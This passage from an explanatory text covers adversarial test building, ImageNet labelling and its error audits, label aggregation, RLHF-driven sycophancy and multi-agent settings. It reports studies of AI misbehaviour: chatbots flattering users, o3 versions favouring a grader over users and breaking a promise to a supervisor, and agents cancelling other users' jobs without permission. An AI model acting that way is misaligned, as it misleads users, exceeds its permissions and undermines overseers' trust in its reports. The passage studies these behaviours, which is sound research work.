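In the first round, 18 per cent of attempts produced a confirmed error. The rate fell to about 8 per cent in the second round and 9 per cent in the third, which also used more varied texts. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the data from all three rounds, got 74, 49 and 44 per cent of the answers right on the three test sets, where guessing would get about 33 per cent. The scores show how later rounds can keep a test difficult as models improve, although much stronger models have appeared since.

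The same selection can make the data unrepresentative. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that tests built to defeat current models guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities researchers want to measure. Such a test leaves out a common type of question if the model used to collect the questions answers that type well. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a varied set of ordinary ones from other sources.

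More rounds of adversarial data collection may help. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on a small set of texts. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26 per cent fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. The result suggests that many rounds cover the task more fully than a few, which overrepresent one model's weaknesses. Such coverage is harder to get when the texts are not limited to a small set. A designer can reduce the risk of skewed data by mixing adversarial and ordinary examples for training, and by keeping a random sample to measure how often the system fails.

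### Maia, a chess program that plays like a person

The strongest opponent is not always the most useful one. A beginner who plays a top chess engine will lose every game, often without understanding why. Engineers can weaken the engine by making it choose bad moves at random, but it may then play ten brilliant moves and give away its queen on the eleventh, which teaches the beginner little about playing against people.

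Maia is a chess engine trained to predict people's moves rather than to win. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained separate versions on online games by players at nine skill levels. Each version learns to give a high probability to the move a person at that level played, whether or not it was good. AlphaGo's training also began by imitating people but continued with self-play to make it win, whereas Maia's stops at imitation. Maia also does not search ahead. It predicted about half of people's moves correctly, more than conventional engines did, even weakened ones.

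A program that predicts people's moves can end up playing better than they do. Suppose 55 per cent of players at some level find the right move in a position, while the others make a variety of mistakes. A program that always plays the most likely move will be right every time in that position. If it instead chose moves at random according to their predicted probabilities, it would make the same mistakes about as often as the players do.

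In the original Maia, the separate versions sometimes made inconsistent predictions for neighbouring levels. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, which replaced them with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* cites both as models that may be designed to resemble human decisions instead of playing as strongly as possible. The Go program KataGo also added a model trained for human-like play in 2024, with example settings that range from imitating a mid-level amateur to playing very strongly while keeping some human style.

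The rules of chess make Maia and its opponent adversaries, but Maia is trained to predict human moves, not to win. Its training rewards a correct prediction equally whether the predicted move wins or loses the game. The designer's choice of this objective makes playing against Maia useful to the learner.

### When opposition serves a common goal

The difference between a contest and the project around it can be put in terms of payoffs. In Beat the Machine, the worker wins when the classifier is wrong, so within the task their goals are adversarial. But the designer wants to know about the error. Suppose each attempt costs the worker effort worth c and finds a genuine error with probability f, the bonus is B, and the error is worth G to the designer once it is known. The worker gains on average if fB > c, and the designer gains if G > B. Both therefore gain whenever

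c/f < B < G.

If each attempt takes effort worth 4 cents and one in five succeeds, any bonus above 20 cents per success makes the work worthwhile. If finding an error is worth $2 to the designer, any bonus between 20 cents and $2 benefits both sides.

This arrangement fails when the bonus rewards examples that provide little useful information. If the worker's own label is wrong, the designer pays for an error the model did not make, which is why Nie and colleagues had other people check the labels. Paying as much for the hundredth example of a mistake as for the first also encourages workers to repeat themselves, even though the hundredth is much less useful.

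Whoever finds a weakness must also report it. A spammer has reason to hide a gap in a filter, because the gap is useful only while the filter's designer does not know about it. Wang and colleagues instead gave KataGo's developer records of their attacker's games to use in training. The attacker's objective was purely adversarial, but the researchers and the developer both wanted to understand the weakness.

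Finally, losing during training must do little harm. KataGo can lose thousands of practice games and use up little more than computing time, and a hate-speech filter can misjudge a worker's example before any user sees it. A triage program should also face its opponents in simulation, because otherwise a patient might be the first person to find a gap in it.

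## How classifiers are trained by people who have no stake in them

The workers in Beat the Machine gained when a classifier was wrong. Most of the people who train image classifiers gain nothing either way.

The best-documented case is ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs that a group at Princeton University started in the late 2000s. Researchers still use part of it to compare image classifiers.

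### How ImageNet got its labels

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories for *ImageNet* from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of its roughly 80,000 noun categories. They searched several image search engines for each category's name, sometimes adding the name of a broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the search in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category. Only about one search result in ten matched its category, so people had to sort the candidates.

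The original plan was for students to do it. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, estimated the work for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, if three people checked every picture at two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600,000,000 seconds.

That is about 19 years for one person working without a break. The team also considered letting a program do part of the sorting, but the resulting collection could only be as accurate as the best programs of the day, and they wanted to train better ones. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled pictures for ImageNet.

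A worker saw a batch of candidate pictures and the definition of one category, with a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that showed it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that workers only confirmed or rejected a label that the search had already proposed. This kept the task quick, but a worker who confirmed that a picture of a crowded desk showed a computer mouse could not add that it also showed a keyboard.

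Some workers are careless, and careful ones can disagree about difficult categories, so Deng and colleagues collected several votes on each picture. They first had at least ten people vote on each picture in a sample from each category, then used those votes to work out how likely a picture was to belong to the category after any combination of answers. The table gives some results for two categories.

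| Votes so far | Chance that it is a cat | Chance that it is a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

For the remaining pictures, the team kept collecting votes until this chance passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat.

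The resulting labels seemed very accurate. An independent group checked pictures from 80 categories and found that, on average, 99.7 per cent were correctly labelled. A subset of 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training pictures, became the basis of an annual competition. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers checked 1,500 of the competition's test pictures and found five errors, so 99.7 per cent of these were also correct.

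In 2010 the best program in the competition failed to name the right category within five guesses for 28 per cent of pictures. The success of a neural network in 2012 led most of the field to adopt that method, and by 2017, long after the workers had been paid, the failure rate had fallen to about 3 per cent.

### What later audits found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. One was the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 pictures that researchers use to score classifiers. A program compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged 5,440 labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged picture, and for 2,916 pictures fewer than three of the five agreed with the label. That is nearly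 6 per cent of the set, and it is a minimum because nobody rechecked the unflagged pictures.

A year earlier, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had described a similar shortcut. Its researchers kept the original label wherever all their models agreed with it and sent the other 24,889 pictures to human raters. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 pictures. They trained seven annotators, who worked through related categories together, wrote a definition of each, and could consult suggestions from several models.

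These annotators found about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong. Nearly a third of the wrong labels were on pictures that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of all pictures show objects from more than one category, so even a correct label was often an arbitrary choice.

The competition's organisers found five errors in their 1,500 pictures, but an error rate of 12 per cent would mean about 180. The difference is most likely due to how the two groups checked the labels. Someone who sees an American sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper" will probably accept the label, because the two snakes look almost identical. Volkov and colleagues identified one such snake only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also revised some category definitions, which can make a previously correct label wrong. Their annotators were not wildlife experts,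 and a second round of checks may still change the 12 per cent figure slightly.

Classifiers learn these errors from the labels. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3 per cent on the original validation labels and 91.4 per cent on the corrected ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that relies much less on those labels, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. About a quarter of EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 was therefore due to the old labels. Northcutt and colleagues had found that larger networks reproduced wrong labels more faithfully than smaller ones, although correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on ImageNet.

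Labelling errors are even more common in test sets that researchers build from pictures that models get wrong. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pictures have wrong labels. A good classifier disagrees with 90 per cent of those labels and makes mistakes on 5 per cent of the correctly labelled pictures. It will seem to fail on 54 mislabelled pictures and 47 others, so more than half of the pictures that seem hard are mislabelled. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of this type, with 10,980 pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that between 36 and 44 per cent of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong, depending on how one allows for the checkers' mistakes.

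### Combining answers from workers of different ability

ImageNet's table of votes treated all workers as equally reliable. Suppose one worker is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent. If the best worker reports a cat in a picture and the other two report no cat, a majority vote gives "no cat".

If half of all pictures show cats and the workers err independently, the chance of getting these three votes is

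- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if there is a cat
- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if there is no cat.

The probability of a cat is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, and the majority is probably wrong. Over many pictures, the majority of these three workers would be right 79 per cent of the time, less often than the best worker alone.

A better method gives each worker's vote a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the worker's accuracy. The best worker gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so six of them would have to agree to outvote the best worker. A worker who is right only 10 per cent of the time gets −2.20 and is just as useful as the best one, because the designer can reverse the answers. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) describes real cases of this, in which workers who were supposed to tick the normal emails ticked the junk instead.

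The result also depends on how common cats are. If only one picture in ten shows a cat, the probability of a cat given the same three votes is 0.31, so "no cat" becomes the better answer.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Designers rarely know how accurate their workers are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate the workers' accuracies and the true answers together. Dawid and Skene were concerned with patient records, which can contain errors, and nobody has the true answers to compare them with.

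The method works because accurate workers agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. If two workers with accuracies a and b answer yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

In the example, the best worker agrees with each of the others on 58 per cent of pictures, while those two agree with each other on 52 per cent. The designer can work out the three accuracies from these rates as long as they can assume that most workers do better than chance, because accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same rates. But the rates differ by only 6 percentage points, and with 100 pictures a measured rate can easily be wrong by 10, so the designer needs thousands of pictures to tell these workers apart.

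Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. It estimates each worker's accuracy by comparing the worker's answers with the current guesses.
2. It uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each label for each picture, as in the example above.

The table shows what happens if the three workers label a very large number of pictures, half of them cats. This simplified version uses a single accuracy for each worker.

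| Round | Estimated accuracies | Probability of a cat after yes, no, no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82, 0.76, 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.77, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Eventually | 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.80 |

Dawid and Skene themselves called the method "slow but sure". It starts with the majority answer, switches to a different one in the sixth round, and takes hundreds more rounds to settle.

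Their full version estimates how often each worker gives each possible answer for each true label. This can reveal a worker who always answers "no" or who confuses two breeds of dog. But it needs a lot of data. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the method must estimate a million numbers per worker, far more than anyone's answers could support. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes simpler versions with one or a few numbers per worker. It also warns that the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting point matters. Another approach trains the classifier directly on everyone's answers and estimates the workers' reliability at the same time. This often works better, probably because the pictures also contain evidence about which answers are right.

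Other versions allow for some pictures being harder than others. One of them, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, gives the chance of a right answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the worker's ability and β is how easy the picture is. A worker with an ability of 1 would be right 88 per cent of the time on a picture with β = 2, but only 55 per cent of the time on one with β = 0.2.

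### When workers make the same mistakes

The standard method assumes that workers' errors are independent given the true label. Some workers break this assumption by sharing their answers, as *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) notes.

Suppose the two weaker workers in the example copy, so that they agree with each other on every picture, while each still agrees with the best worker on 58 per cent. Dawid and Skene's method can fit these rates perfectly by giving the two copiers an accuracy of 1 and the best worker an accuracy of 0.58. It would then assign complete certainty to the copiers' labels, which are wrong 40 per cent of the time. Without an answer key, no one could detect the mistake from the votes.

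Workers can also make the same mistakes without cheating. Many people would confuse the two snakes for the same reason, and asking more people would only make the wrong label look more certain. *Max-MIG* (2019) describes another case, in which a task is so hard that many workers save effort by always choosing the same category.

Researchers have extended the method to deal with some of these problems. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) reviews models that look for groups of workers who make similar errors. *Max-MIG* proposes a method that can cope with highly correlated mistakes, provided that some of the workers are experts whose biases are independent of each other. The designer does not need to know who these experts are. If everyone makes the same mistake, only outside evidence, such as the biologist's identification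 of the snake, can correct it.

### Test questions and bonuses

Designers can also try to get better answers in the first place. According to Kashima and colleagues, workers on many crowdsourcing sites aren't paid until the person who posted the task approves their work, and that person can exclude anyone with a low approval rate. This discourages "spam workers", who try to earn as much as they can with as little effort as possible. But new workers have no record, and a good record on one kind of task may not predict how well someone will do on another.

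A more direct check is to mix in pictures whose labels the designer already knows. *LSUN* (2015), which describes another large image collection, reports paid tasks of 205 pictures each, 55 of which were there only for quality control. Workers started with 15 tutorial pictures and then continued without immediate feedback. More than a quarter of the work therefore produced no new labels. In the earlier example of a person who reports cats to a machine, checking a quarter of the answers was just enough for a bonus to make looking worthwhile.

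Suppose workers must answer at least eight of ten yes-or-no test questions correctly. The test will reject about 95 per cent of those who guess, but also about 7 per cent of those who are right 90 per cent of the time. If the questions ask whether a picture shows a cat, and only one picture in ten does, someone who always answers "no" will get nine right and pass. A designer can prevent this by using equal numbers of pictures with and without cats.

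For some tasks, having workers check each other's work is cheaper. ImageNet's team also needed boxes drawn around objects, which takes much longer than answering yes or no. One worker drew a box, another checked that it fitted tightly, and a third checked that every object had a box. The team used test pictures with known answers only for the two checking jobs. In an evaluation of ten categories, 99.2 per cent of the boxes were accurate.

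### Labels as a by-product of something else

People will also label pictures without pay if they get something else from it. Dellermann and colleagues list fun and intellectual exchange among the possible incentives.

In the ESP Game, which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn introduced in 2004, two players saw the same picture and typed words that might describe it. They scored when they typed the same word. Because they could not communicate, their best strategy was to type words that the picture would suggest to anyone. Players labelled millions of pictures this way while trying only to score points.

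The game's scoring also weakened it. Deng and colleagues point out that players in a hurry chose everyday words, such as "bird" instead of "sparrow". Even if both players knew the bird was a sparrow, "bird" was the safer guess at what the other would type. Some labels were also ambiguous, such as "bank", which could mean the side of a river or a place that holds money. ImageNet avoided both problems by giving workers a category and its definition.

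Von Ahn and colleagues later applied a similar idea in reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs. A visitor had to type two distorted words. The system had the correct answer for one, which served as the test. The other came from a scanned book or newspaper, and text-recognition software had failed to read it. If the visitor typed the test word correctly, the system counted their answer for the other word as a vote on what that word was. Visitors only wanted to get into the website, but since they could not tell which word was the test, they had to try to read both.

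Citizen science projects such as Galaxy Zoo rely on volunteers' interest in the subject. If volunteers want the science to succeed, their goals are not fully independent of the project's. This can make their labels more valuable than paid workers' labels. Volkov and colleagues' annotators checked difficult species on iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify wildlife photographs. Volkov and colleagues recommend sources like this over ordinary crowdsourcing for categories that need specialist knowledge.

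Among people with an interest in a subject, the most active contributors have the most influence on the combined labels. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* suggests, from tests on artificial data, that correcting for this improves the labels if those contributors are less accurate than the rest, but makes the labels worse if they are more accurate.

### Paying for agreement without rewarding laziness

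Test questions require some known answers. If a designer has none, one option is to pay workers when they agree with each other, much as the ESP Game did. But suppose cats appear in 10 per cent of pictures and honest workers are right 90 per cent of the time. Two honest workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Two workers who always answer "no" without looking agree every time. If agreement pays 1, they earn 1 per picture and the honest workers earn only 0.82.

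Paying workers for agreeing with the majority can also penalise the best of them. In the earlier example of three workers, the best worker disagrees with the other two on 18 per cent of pictures and is right in four-fifths of those cases.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to avoid rewarding workers who agree without making an effort. Their rule rewards two workers when their answers for the same picture match and subtracts a penalty when their answers for different pictures match. If their answers match just as often on different pictures, the matches contain no information about the pictures.

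In the example, an honest worker answers "cat" for 18 per cent of pictures: 9 per cent that show cats and 9 per cent by mistake. The answers of two honest workers to two unrelated pictures therefore match with probability

0.18² + 0.82² ≈ 0.705.

Honest workers earn 0.82 − 0.705 ≈ 0.115 on average. If both workers always answer "no", they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Workers who guess at random also earn 0, however often they guess "cat". A worker who always answers "no" while the other is honest earns 0.82 − 0.82 = 0.

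If a proportion p of pictures show cats and both workers have accuracy a, the average payment is

2p(1 − p)(2a − 1)².

Payments are therefore small when a category is rare. If half the pictures had cats, the same workers would earn 0.32. If looking at a picture takes effort worth 0.1, as in the cat-report example, a payment of 0.115 barely makes looking worthwhile. A designer can strengthen the incentive by multiplying all payments by a constant, but this costs more.

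A more serious weakness is that the rule also rewards any other information the workers share, even if it has nothing to do with cats. Suppose half the pictures have a green background, and two workers both answer "cat" whenever they see green. They agree on every picture they share and on half of unrelated pairs, so they earn 0.5 each, more than four times what honest workers earn. Strangers who cannot communicate would find it difficult to coordinate on such a scheme, but it becomes easy if they all have access to the same language model.

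### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33 and 46 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. The share may differ for other kinds of work, because these models are especially convenient for writing tasks. Test questions are less useful against models than against careless people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an automated survey respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks.

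A model may well be more accurate than the worker who uses it, but Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can pay workers more for copying a model's answers than for honest work, even when the answers are wrong. If two workers submit the same model's answers, and the model labels 10 per cent of pictures as cats, each worker earns 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18, even if none of those pictures shows a cat. Honest workers earn 0.115.

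Designers can also openly use models as labellers. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier study of difficult pictures in which their trained annotators reconsidered labels that differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted the model's label or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a model alone now does better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. If so, people and machines achieve synergy in labelling. The researchers base this conclusion partly on their experience of the project, and not on an experiment that compared all three.

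Using several models does not provide as many independent opinions as it might seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 natural language inference questions and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the models provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

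independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of questions, hardly more than the best single model's 71.8. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so the models would probably score higher on more ordinary ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for a different group, in which ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

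*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends Dawid and Skene's method for combining models with different patterns of error. In Kohli's tests, the method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on one set of questions (70.7 per cent against 72.0) and slightly better on another (89.5 against 88.7). Weights based on the correct answers hardly helped either. People seem to err more independently than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human answers are worth between four and six independent ones, although this assumes that the people are interchangeable.

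Models can also miss errors that people find. *Hard or Mislabeled?* describes a set of 140 pictures that people labelled without seeing the original labels. About 10 per cent of the original labels were wrong, and the models checking them found only one of the errors.

As models catch up with untrained workers, companies have more reason to pay for expertise, most clearly among the raters who train chatbots. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators and planned to hire many more specialists.

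Disputes over pay and conditions are older than language models. Hara and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median worker on Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour, partly because workers weren't paid for the time they spent looking for tasks or for some of the work they did. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels to train a classifier to detect such text. In May 2025, a lawsuit in California accused the labelling company Surge AI of wrongly treating workers as independent contractors, which would deprive them of the wages and benefits due to employees.

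A 2024 European Union directive on platform work requires member states to presume that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Labellers who win better pay through such rules will not necessarily become more accurate, because a higher flat rate rewards the number of answers rather than the care taken over them. But fairness is a good enough reason to pay them properly, even if the classifier does not improve.

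### Designing for people with no stake

A classifier can only learn what its labellers notice and report. ImageNet's labellers reported whether a picture seemed to fit a label that a search engine had proposed. More votes on each picture would have removed more of the random errors, but identifying the other objects in it would have required a different question. Volkov and colleagues' annotators found that they could not decide every case in advance, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. They revised their instructions repeatedly, which would have been difficult with thousands of strangers who each stayed for a few minutes.

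Designers should tell labellers as much as possible about the categories and the difficult cases, though not which pictures are test questions. It is less clear whether labellers should see a model's suggestions, which help them notice objects they would otherwise miss but may lead different labellers to make the same mistake. Volkov and colleagues hid which model each suggestion came from and left labellers free to ignore the suggestions, but acknowledge that some labels may still have been influenced.

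A designer needs evidence from outside the labelling process to tell whether the labels are good. ImageNet's training and validation labels came from the same procedure, so a classifier could score well partly by repeating the procedure's mistakes. The other measure of success is the labellers' hourly earnings, and the designer should count unpaid time when calculating them.

Careless workers are fairly manageable, since test questions and repeated votes catch many of them. Shared mistakes are more dangerous because workers who make the same mistake agree with each other, and designers usually take agreement as a sign of quality. A designer with the budget for 1,000 more labels may do better to spend part of it on having an expert check a random sample of the pictures on which everyone agreed.

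## Systems that combine several goal relations

A chatbot has different goal relations with different people. Like ImageNet's labellers, the raters who help train it for flat pay have goals independent of its own. But someone who asks it for advice expects it to share their goal.

### How ratings train a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and often on human preferences as well. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

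1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

RLHF can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the more flattering one 55 per cent of the time. The reward model will score it about 0.2 higher. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best strategy for the chatbot has

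new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(0.2/β).

If the original model flattered users in 20 per cent of its answers and β is 0.1, the trained model will do so in about 65 per cent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) increases when sycophantic answers are more common among high-scoring answers than among answers overall.

Actual ratings may contribute less to sycophancy than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three collections of ratings, the preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable than the others. In one collection, raters often marked down answers that validated the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and found that it increased between the original and final versions in every family of models, but that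 the stages that used preferences added little or nothing. A small preference can still matter if developers train heavily on it, so the effect probably varies between chatbots.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

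OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

This feedback came from users, not from paid raters with no stake in the answers. People who want good advice can still reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear, much as viewers can reward a feed for videos they later regret watching.

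*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models' answers supported the poster in 51 per cent of cases. Fortune (2026) reported the study's publication in *Science* the following March.

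In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either justified their behaviour or criticised it. Those who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

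The experiment may exaggerate the effect of flattery because the researchers had instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so its criticism could account for some of the difference. It also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a better design, randomly assigning 1,400 adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

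### When a model sides with its grader

Developers also train models with automatic graders, such as programs that check whether a model's code works. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that has learned to get high scores will behave exactly like one that has learned to help users. The score-seeking model's goals match users' goals on every outcome that came up in training, but the two have common goals only if their goals match on all outcomes.

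*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these models apart. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy then used the first style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second copy used it in 30 per cent, the gap of 50 percentage points would show that the model followed the grader's preference over the users'.

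They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leaders and against a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

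In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
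|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so testing only under those conditions would have been misleading.

These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and safety training might have changed them. Training on the documents could also have altered the models in unintended ways. But when Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

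### Personal agents that shop for people

A personal agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as finding and buying a laptop. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, identifies three parties in such a purchase, each with its own objective. The user wants something useful but may not be able to say exactly what. The agent works from a more precise version of the request, such as a laptop under 1.2 kg with at least 16 hours of battery life. The platform that sells the laptop wants sales and revenue.

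| Parties | Where their objectives meet | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Both succeed if the purchase suits the user | The agent may meet every stated requirement but miss an unstated one |
| Agent and platform | The platform makes a sale by meeting the agent's requirements | The agent compares rival platforms, and sellers may tailor product data to mislead it |
| User and platform | Both gain from a purchase that the user is happy with | The platform may use time-limited offers and page layout to sell more |

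Suppose a laptop is worth $1,000 to the user and costs the platform $800. At a price of $950, the user gains $50 and the platform gains $150. Kalai and Kalai's method splits these gains into a team game that gives each side $100 and a contest that moves $50 from the user to the platform. A different price would change only the contest.

The agent should therefore tell the platform how much battery life the user needs, since this helps the platform find a suitable laptop, but not the most the user would pay. Sun's example request, to maximise battery life while keeping the price under $1,000, reveals the budget, although Sun expects platforms to try to infer more about users from their agents' requests. An agent that can compare several platforms has some protection, because a platform that charges too much may lose the sale.

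Sun limits the argument to purchases, because an agent can choose a film for someone but cannot enjoy it for them. The paper also assumes that the agent acts only for its user, which will not always be true. The company that provides the agent might take commissions from sellers, and it would then be a fourth party with its own aims.

### When everyone has an agent

An agent that serves its own user well can still make things worse for a group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in four simulated settings where people shared something limited: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. The single agent did better in every setting.

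In the computing setting, researchers had more jobs than their shared budget could cover. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

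Some of the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, and this usually went with a higher group score. A designer who looked only at that score would miss the harm to those users.

Conflicting goals may not be the main reason the teams did worse. The single agent also had everyone's requests in one place, so the experiment changed the information each agent had as well as whom it served. In the group-order setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent this request, but often completed the order before receiving it. When the researchers blocked agents from checking out with unread messages, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 teams that had previously failed honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent when they retried without the block.

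In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time. Agents can also struggle when they have the same goal. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a study in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a task.

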